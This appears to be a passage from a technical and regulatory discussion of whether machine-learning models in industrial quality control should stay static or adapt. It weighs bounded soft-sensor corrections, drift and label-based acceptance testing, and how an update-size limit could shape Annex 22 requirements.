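Small corrections are the easiest to approve in advance. Suppose engineers may add a correction c to a soft sensor's output, but never more than two units in either direction. If the original error is e, then

|e + c| ≤ |e| + 2

so the update can make any single estimate worse by at most two units, however wrong the labels behind it are. An assessor can judge that worst case before the first update. The limit doesn't stop drift from making e itself larger, so the operator still needs labels to monitor the result.

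Retraining a whole neural network has no such simple limit. Two versions with almost the same average accuracy can give opposite results for the same weld. A procedure for full retraining would therefore need an acceptance test each time, using the fresh labels described earlier.

### Should critical models stay static?

The main argument for static models concerns evidence, because all the labels collected since approval apply to the same version and an investigator can reproduce any decision the model made. A broken sensor can make a static model's outputs wrong only until technicians repair the sensor, since the bad data can't alter the model. A batch of wrong labels can distort the measured error rate, but not the model's predictions.

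The strongest objection to static models is that the plant can change even when the model doesn't. When P(Y|X) changes, the approval evidence is out of date, just as it would be after an update. Static models also prolong the harm from drift. In the earlier timeline, the weld plant took until day 25 to replace its classifier, which by then had made 4,800 extra errors. Defenders of static models can answer that good fallbacks would prevent most of this harm, but the plant would have to pay for fallbacks it may rarely use.

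Controlled adaptation is most attractive where drift never stops. If electrodes wear a little every day, each approved version is slightly out of date when it goes into service. Plain retraining helped a great deal in Trat's study of a forge and a furniture supply chain, although the models there received every true outcome immediately. Supporters can also argue that a plant with too few labels to test each nightly version can test the updating procedure instead. Thirty nights of updates provide 1,500 labels, enough to estimate the procedure's average error rate fairly precisely.

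But the average error rate can be low even when one version is dangerous. If 29 versions have an error rate of 1% and one has a rate of 31%, the average is only 2%. The plant also hasn't tested tonight's version, and the procedure's good record may come from a month without any difficult changes. An anytime-valid test doesn't remove this problem, because it guarantees a limit on false alarms, not on the damage from one bad day.

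The case for adaptation is therefore strongest for soft sensors that get regular laboratory results and need only small corrections, and weakest for inspection of rare, hidden defects. A blanket ban on adaptive models treats both cases alike. Annex 22 could instead base its requirements on how much an update can change the output and how soon labels would reveal a mistake. A correction of at most two units, with an assay every eight hours, would then need far less evidence than nightly retraining of a model that inspects vials for cracks.
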